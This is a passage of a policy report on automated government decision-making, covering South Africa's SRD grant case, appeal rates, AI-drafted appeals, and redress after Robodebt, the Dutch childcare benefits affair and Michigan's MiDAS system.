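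Judge Twala started from the rule that a South African government must explain why a policy affecting social rights is reasonable, and found that it had had plenty of opportunity to do so. The government had not answered the applicants' sworn accounts of how database errors had excluded them, so that evidence stood. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and Twala thought it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's records up to date. He also rejected the check on applicants' bank accounts, which SASSA had called a blunt instrument in its own reports, because it ignored why money had arrived and because some people share an account with relatives.

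Twala agreed that a large grant needs protection against fraud, but he concluded that the government had designed these checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify but budgeted for no more than 10.5 million. It conceded that the appeal was too narrow and argued that a wider one would correct the checks' mistakes. Twala replied that people would still suffer from the delay.

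Twala declared both checks invalid and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He defined income as regular money from work, business or investments, which excludes a one-off loan. He also deleted the word "not" from the regulation so that people could submit new evidence on appeal. SASSA was failing to pay 10–15% of successful applicants each month, and Twala gave the agency four months to produce a plan to address the delays.

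The ruling seems strongest on the database check, whose faults the government had largely admitted. The order against the bank check is more open to challenge. The claimants had proposed a narrower order that would have SASSA report to the court on how it was fixing specific faults and disregard the bank results until it had done so. Twala instead removed the legal basis for the check, which would leave SASSA with little more than applicants' own statements. An appeal court could accept all the evidence of error and still prefer the narrower order.

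Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *South Africa* (Damons, 2026), a report of the hearing, quotes the government's warning that replacing the automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", since its system covers about 15 million people. The Treasury said the changes the claimants wanted could cost up to R139 billion a year. The government's lawyer accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected. An appeal can correct these errors only if it accepts new evidence.

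The judges had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal normally suspends a South African court's order, and SASSA was still checking bank accounts every month when the judges heard the case. The government has extended the grant to March 2028, but says it cannot finalise a permanent replacement until the court decides.

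### Whether judicial review suits automated decisions

The South African claimants challenged written regulations and had dozens of witnesses. An individual who thinks a trained model misjudged her would have more difficulty in an English court. The Law Commission considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. Its project on these decisions, which it first suggested in 2021, could lead to a general legal framework, separate reforms for particular departments, or only a guide to good practice. The legal charity JUSTICE (2021) agreed that the law needed review. New Zealand's government asked for a similar study in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

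Judicial review normally deals with questions of law, on written evidence, as Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, explains in his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025). Judges rarely hear experts, allow cross-examination or order a public body to disclose documents. They rely instead on the body's duty of candour, which requires it to explain all the relevant facts. But an official cannot explain a model she does not understand. Lord Sales thinks claimants may need to see the code, under confidentiality rules if it is commercially sensitive, and to call experts whom the other side can question. He expects using experts to be slow and expensive.

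*Administrative law and the machines of government* (Cobbe, 2019) considers how English administrative law applies to machine-learning decisions, and *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) considers how it applies to officials who trust a system too much. Several existing rules apply fairly easily. An official who accepts every flag may be unlawfully giving up her statutory discretion, and one who never opens the file may have ignored relevant facts. The claimants in *Johnson*, the Universal Credit case about early paydays, and in *Bridges* won without examining source code. As Sales notes, the court rules already permit oral evidence, experts and disclosure where a case needs them, so judges could adapt a good deal without waiting for Parliament.

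A claim can also change a public body's practice even if it never reaches judgment. In 2020 the Home Office stopped using a tool that graded visa applications by risk after a migrants' rights charity brought a judicial review. Visa applicants benefited, but no court decided whether the tool was lawful.

Existing law seems adequate when somebody can state the rule the system applies, or when the public body has skipped a check it had a duty to make. The Law Commission's concern is better founded when a claimant has to show that a model weighed her facts wrongly, because she would need an expert, and few people who have just lost a benefit can pay for one.

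### How many mistakes appeals correct

A tribunal can correct only the cases that reach it. At the lower threshold, 1,960 rightful claimants lose their payments. If 10% of them appeal and 75% of those win, the tribunal corrects 147 cases. The other 1,813 remain uncorrected, 49 because the claimant lost the appeal and 1,764 because the claimant never appealed.

Real appeal rates can be very different. Twala reports about 8.1 million applications for the South African grant for April 2022 and 5.6 million approvals, which leaves about 2.5 million people without it. The tribunal received 1,165,369 appeals for that month, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. If few applications were still pending, nearly half of the people refused the grant appealed. Anyone with a phone can easily appeal online, and applicants face a new decision every month.

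If 47% of the office's 1,960 claimants appealed and only 1.1% of those won, as in South Africa's later figures, about ten would get their money back. That estimate is probably too low, because many of the South Africans who appealed may not have been entitled. In Australia's aged-care system, 13% of completed reviews changed the decision. If 10% of the 1,960 appealed and won at that rate, the office would correct about 25 cases. To know whether its appeals process works, a public body therefore needs to measure both how often people appeal and how often they win. It should also check whether people can submit the evidence that would prove them right.

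Preventing mistakes can help far more people than correcting them on appeal. With the higher threshold and the same reviewers, officials would wrongly stop about 390 claims instead of 1,960. That would spare nearly 1,570 people, more than ten times the 147 who win on appeal. However, the office would also stop fewer wrong claims, 900 instead of 1,440.

### Claimants who use AI

Chatbots are making it easier to appeal. A claimant can ask one to explain a letter and draft an appeal in a few minutes, even if she struggles with the official language. This could help some of the 1,764 people who would otherwise not appeal, but it also helps people who have no case. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaint bodies.

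Suppose chatbots raise the appeal rate to 20% for both the 1,960 people wrongly stopped and the 1,440 rightly stopped. If nobody in the second group wins, the figures change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from rightful claimants | 196 | 392 |
| Appeals from people no longer entitled | 72 | 288 |
| Total appeals | 268 | 680 |
| Appeals that succeed | 147 | 294 |
| Success rate | 55% | 43% |

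Twice as many people get their money back, but the tribunal has two and a half times as much work. A rightful claimant who appeals is as likely to win as before, but a manager who saw only the falling success rate might conclude that claimants were abusing the system. If the tribunal can hear only 268 cases a year, 412 people will still be waiting at the end of the first year, and some will have evidence as simple as Ms Reed's.

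AI-written appeals can also contain invented law. In June 2025 the High Court in England warned lawyers about this after a homelessness claim against a London council cited cases that did not exist. A claimant without a lawyer is less likely to notice such an error, and an official may spend an hour looking for the invented case.

The office can reduce this work by asking on its appeal form which fact is wrong and what document proves it. Ms Reed would need to write one sentence and attach her payslip. An official could then restore her benefit the same day, before the appeal reached the tribunal.

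## Repairing harm done to many people at once

After appeals, 1,813 of the benefits office's rightful claimants were still without their money. Suppose an auditor investigates a random sample of stopped claims from scratch and shows the office roughly how many people it has wronged. The office could announce a scheme and invite them to apply. If 40% did, it would pay about 725 people and leave 1,088 unpaid, some of whom would never have heard of the scheme. It could also try to find all 1,813 itself, but that takes more work and depends on records it may not have kept.

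### Eight steps

The first two steps are the most urgent, because a running system goes on making mistakes and old logs may delete themselves.

1. Stop the system, or at least stop acting on its output. This includes collecting money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in its *Report* (2023), recommended that Australia's benefits agency not pursue a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows that.
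2. Keep the records. The office should suspend all routine deletion and save the logs, every version of the model, the instructions to staff and any legal advice.
3. Find everyone affected, including people who have moved away, stopped claiming or died.
4. Reverse the decisions without waiting for applications.
5. Repay what people lost, with interest. For the office this means arrears. An agency that collected false debts has to refund them.
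6. Compensate people for further loss, such as bank charges, an eviction or an illness.
7. Correct records that went to others, such as debt collectors and other public bodies. The office should also correct its own training data, or the next model will learn from these 1,813 files as examples of wrong claims.
8. Report publicly how many people the office harmed, how many it has found and paid, and how many are still waiting.

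### How Robodebt invented debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government compared what benefit claimants had reported earning each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Those records did not show when people had earned the money, so the government's system spread it evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits.

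The agency then asked the person to explain the difference. If she did not send enough evidence, often about jobs she had left years before, the agency decided she owed a debt. It could take the money from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

This was unlawful because a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. Government lawyers had raised the problem in late 2014, before the scheme began. In February 2015, officials told the responsible ministers that the law would need to change. By early March, the cabinet proposal stated that no new law was necessary and did not mention averaging. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes at length the Royal Commission's account of this reversal.

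Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else. The rulings helped the people who had appealed, and could have ended the scheme if someone with the power to stop it had acted on them. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. The benefits office could do the same at little cost by having its head of complaints read every appeal it loses.

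### Refunds and two settlements

The government used averaged income to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It stopped in November 2019, the month a group of claimants began a class action, and in 2020 it promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. By the time the case settled, the government had refunded A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had collected, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

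The first settlement added A$112 million, mainly to compensate people for the time they had been without their money. Justice Murphy approved it in June 2021. Of the roughly 648,000 people it covered, about 254,000 got no payment, either because the agency had never collected anything from them or because their debts were based on payslips and other real evidence. The rest received their shares in 2022. Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022) shows that 44% of the payments were for A$100 or less and only 5% for more than A$1,000.

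Justice Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two claimants asked to reopen the settlement so they could argue misfeasance in public office, which an official commits by knowingly or recklessly exceeding her powers and knowingly or recklessly risking harm.

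The government agreed in September 2025 to pay up to A$548.5 million more, without admitting liability, and Justice Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. The total includes A$475 million for compensation, A$13.5 million for lawyers, and up to A$60 million for running the scheme. Beach deducted A$35 million from the compensation for the company that financed the case, along with some smaller sums, which left about A$440 million for claimants. No court decided the misfeasance claim, but Beach thought it was particularly strong from 2017, when officials could see the problems and kept going. The second compensation fund is more than four times the size of the first settlement, which gives some idea of how much the missing documents were worth to the people affected.

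The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, which nobody had lawfully owed. Compensation and associated costs account for about A$660 million.

Payment has been slow. The first refunds came about six years after the lawyers' warning, and the first compensation about eight. Under the new settlement, the law firm running the scheme expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some people will therefore receive these payments more than a decade after the agency first demanded money from them.

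A benefits agency can also accidentally take back compensation by counting it as income and cutting the person's benefit. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says the government will prevent this. Recipients still have to report changes in their bank balances, which could affect some benefits.

### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission referred several people for further investigation. By September 2024 the public service's own inquiry had led to fines and demotions, but no dismissals. Some of those involved had already left the public service, and the Royal Commission recommended changing the law so that former agency heads could also face inquiries and disciplinary findings.

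In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on six people. It concluded that two former senior officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). One of the four was Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet in 2015 and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question. The two findings are compatible, since a minister can fail in his duties without being corrupt.

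Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). With accurate answers, the Ombudsman might have exposed the legal doubts about the scheme two years before it ended. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions it obtained during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. An inquiry of this kind may therefore establish what happened without making a conviction more likely.

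### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and concluded that this was discriminatory. The model also learned from experience. Officials received no information about why it had given someone a high score, so a parent who asked why she had been selected could not have got a proper answer, even from the person handling her file.

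The model was only one cause of the harm. Teams at the tax authority also investigated whole childminding agencies for fraud and stopped payments to the parents who used them. Officials and judges read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit over a small error, such as not paying part of their own contribution. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. It is not clear how many of these families the model had selected, so the common claim that an algorithm caused the whole affair is unsupported.

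In 2017 an in-house lawyer advised that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of about 300 families and should compensate them. The national ombudsman publicly reached a similar conclusion that August. The first of these families received compensation in late 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 on what it called "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

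By then the government had promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, however much they had lost. Parents who had lost more than that could ask for a full assessment of their case and then for further compensation. The government also cancelled victims' debts to public bodies, paid off many of their private debts, and later gave their children between €2,000 and €10,000 each.

Nearly 70,000 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and the authorities have recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. The flat payments were fairly quick, but the full assessments took years because staff had to reconstruct old decisions from incomplete files. The recovery agency missed so many legal deadlines that it had to pay parents penalties. The government first set aside about €500 million, but within two years it expected the recovery to cost more than €5 billion, and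 the estimates kept rising.

The authority had also kept a list of about 270,000 people it suspected of fraud, many on weak grounds, and shared information from it with other public bodies. Correcting these shared records has to be a separate task with its own deadline, because paying a parent €30,000 does not remove her name from another agency's files.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claims with employers' wage reports and, like Robodebt, could spread a person's earnings evenly across weeks, including those she had not worked. When the figures conflicted, it sent a short questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she didn't answer within about ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding against her without any official looking at the case. She then had to repay the benefit,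 plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the benefit, which the state could collect from her wages and tax refunds.

Lawyers challenged the system in federal court in April 2015, and later that year the agency stopped making these decisions by computer alone. In 2017 it reviewed the old cases and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone were wrong. The error rate was lower, at 44%, for the 22,589 findings in which officials had been involved. In all, the state had wrongly accused people of fraud about 44,000 times.

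The agency refunded about $21 million, which covered only the money it had taken. Some of those affected had lost their homes or gone bankrupt in the meantime. They sued for damages in 2015, and the state argued for years that they could not. In 2022 Michigan's highest court ruled that people could claim money from the state for this kind of violation of their constitutional rights, and a $20 million settlement followed. When a judge gave final approval in 2024, about 3,000 people were eligible for a share, far fewer than 44,000, partly because the case concerned people whose money the state had taken.

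### Fixed rules and trained models

The Dutch tax authority used machine learning, while Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules. The Royal Commission called Robodebt's rules "extremely rigid" and said they stayed the same until a person changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
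| Technology | Fixed rules | Machine-learning risk score, alongside fraud teams and a harsh repayment rule | Fixed rules |
| Scale | About 433,000 people | Roughly 40,000 parents recognised as victims | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings |
| First clear warning | Late 2014 | 2017 | 2015 |
| First repayment or compensation | 2020 | Late 2019 | By 2017 |
| Compensation for further loss | 2022, then late 2026 to 2028 | From 2021 for flat payments; full assessments took years longer | 2024 |

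This limits how much public bodies that use current AI can learn from the three cases. When a fixed rule is unlawful, everyone it affected has the same complaint. Australia's government could search its records for debts based on averaging and cancel them all, without deciding whether any particular person had been overpaid.

The invented office has no such shortcut. Its officials stopped 3,400 claims, 1,960 of them wrongly, and 3,253 remain stopped after the successful appeals. The auditor's sample shows that about 1,813 of these people are entitled to their benefit and 1,440 are not, but it does not identify which people are in each group. If the office restored every payment at once, it would pay about £725,000 a month to people who were entitled and £576,000 to people who were not. Investigating every case for two hours would take about 6,500 hours, or the work of four to five full-time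 staff for a year.

The office can probably afford to investigate every case, and it could start where mistakes are most likely. It could use its logs to find files that a reviewer had open for less than a minute. If the office kept the old model instead of letting its supplier overwrite it, it could also run both versions on the same renewals and list everyone whom only the July version flagged.

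If the stops had taken effect overnight based on the score alone, the case would be closer to Robodebt. None of the stops would have a legal basis, so the office could reverse them all together.

Harm done by AI agents would be even harder to repair, because an agent may harm people at different steps and in different ways. One claimant might lose a payment while another has trouble with an employer whom the agent contacted. No repair on this scale has been completed that the office could learn from. The office would need its logs even to identify the kinds of harm, and should probably search them for every action that affected someone outside the office, such as a suspension, a letter or an email.

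### Waiting for applications or paying automatically

Australia has used both methods for the same people. The government itself identified the debts it had to refund and returned most of the money within about a year. To receive anything from the 2026 settlement, people had to register by 6 March, with late registrations accepted until 15 May. About 125,000 registered.

Beach put the registration rate at around 34.4% and considered it neither impressively high nor troublingly low. He accepted that many of those affected probably struggle with bureaucracy of any kind, and that some may not have registered for that reason. One objector had made the same point, adding that people had not needed to register for the first settlement. Beach answered that the new settlement was more complex and that registration was appropriate. A Services Australia leaflet does refer to people who "registered"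 for the 2022 payments, so the two schemes may differ less than the objector thought.

His argument is convincing for people who want to claim for an illness or a lost home, because the government has no record of those losses. It is weaker for people who repaid a false debt. The government already knows who they are and is supplying the data that sorts them into categories, and they need no further proof to receive a fixed payment under the scheme.

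The limited size of the compensation fund is a better explanation. The fixed payment for this group is A$1,750. The government collected false debts from about 381,000 people, and paying each of them that amount would cost A$667 million, well over the fund's A$440 million. Dividing the fund equally would give each person about A$1,150 and leave nothing extra for people with serious losses. The scheme can afford A$1,750 only because most people did not register. In November 2025, the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave a range of A$750 to A$1,750 for this payment, and the final figure was the maximum.

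A government that sets aside a fixed sum has to choose between paying more to those who apply and paying less to everyone harmed. Any money left over goes back to the government, so it has a financial reason not to look hard for people who have not applied. The benefits office could avoid this by promising an amount per person instead of a total, and by publishing how many people it has not yet found.

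Automatic payment also has practical difficulties. People change banks, and some will suspect that an unexpected message about money is a scam. Someone who has left a violent partner may not want a letter sent to her old address. The office could pay into the last account it used, write to those whose payments fail, and ask advice charities to help find the rest. Someone outside the office should check its list. Under Services Australia's *Settlement distribution scheme implementation plan* for the first Australian settlement, the agency sorted people into categories and an independent assurer checked a sample.

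### Flat payments and individual assessment

The 2026 settlement lets most claimants choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is quick and needs little or no evidence. People who repaid a false debt get A$1,750, while those who never paid get A$1,000 if they can show the debt caused them some other loss. In an individual assessment, claimants can seek their actual financial losses, up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed from a loss, and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness or another personal injury. They can also seek aggravated damages, which have no cap, for conduct that made the harm worse. If the assessed claims exceed the money available, everyone's share falls in proportion, but on the evidence before him Beach expected the fund to cover them almost in full.

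Several people died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Close relatives and partners who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death can also claim under the new settlement. Their payment is not fixed, and they must prove both the illness and that the debt contributed to the death.

A simple example shows why it makes sense to offer a choice. Suppose that, apart from the arrears, 95% of the office's 1,813 claimants each lost £200 in bank charges and late fees, and the other 5%, about 91 people, each lost £10,000 because they were evicted. The total loss is about £1.25 million.

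- If the office divides that sum equally, each person gets about £690. Most receive over three times what they lost, and the 91 are more than £9,000 short.
- If it assesses everyone at a cost of £400 a case, each person gets the right amount, but the office spends £725,000 on assessments, mostly to confirm losses of £200.
- If it pays everyone £200 automatically and assesses only those who ask for more, it might spend as little as £36,000 on assessments and still compensate the 91 in full.

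The third result is too optimistic, because some people with small losses would ask for an assessment and some of the 91 would be too ill or exhausted to gather evidence. One objector to the Australian settlement argued that Robodebt's victims had often been too poor to see a doctor at the time and so had no medical records to prove their illness. Beach expected the administrators to be sensible about missing documents. The office could help by accepting a statement from a relative or a social worker, and by searching its own files, which may contain a letter from the claimant saying she was about to lose her home.

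The Dutch scheme shows the risks of a large flat payment. A parent who had lost €2,000 received the same €30,000 as one who had lost her house, so people with doubtful claims had a strong reason to apply. Staff then had to check tens of thousands of applications from people they did not recognise as victims, while parents with the worst losses waited. A lower automatic payment, with the savings spent on more assessors, might have helped those parents sooner. But the government had spent years treating parents as fraudsters over small errors, so it had good reason not to start by asking them all for proof of their losses.

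### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain on their websites in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended considering a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but these two asked it only to "consider" a change, so accepting them committed it to little.

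From November 2024 to January 2025, the Australian government consulted the public on a framework for automated decision-making. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, people asked to be told when an agency had used automation, to receive clear explanations, and to have a person who could correct mistakes. The department received 41 submissions but only 20 survey responses, so the survey is poor evidence of what Australians in general want.

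In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. The framework is one of five priorities for AI safety (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). The announcement came three years after the Royal Commission reported and amid criticism of the aged-care tool that assessors could not override. Meanwhile, a government bill on disability insurance would let computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that such decisions would be harder to review.

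The bill that the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced on 7 September 2026 would require human oversight of high-risk decisions. It would also give people a right to fast review, as Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) explains, and create a public register of automated systems under the Commonwealth Ombudsman, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, states that the bill would stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions.

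In late November OPAX still listed the bill as before Parliament, with no votes or further stages recorded since Chaney introduced it. Bills from independent MPs rarely become law without the government's support, so this one may mainly influence what the government puts in its own framework.

A public register alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt. The Ombudsman's 2017 report discussed the averaging openly, and the scheme still ran until November 2019. An auditor who could demand the government's legal advice might have achieved more. The measures Chaney and the Royal Commission describe mostly concern how agencies make decisions and how individuals challenge them. A right to review would help Ms Reed, who has a payslip and knows where to send it. To help the 1,088 people who never apply, the law would also have to require an agency that finds a fault in one case to look for everyone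 else affected by that fault.
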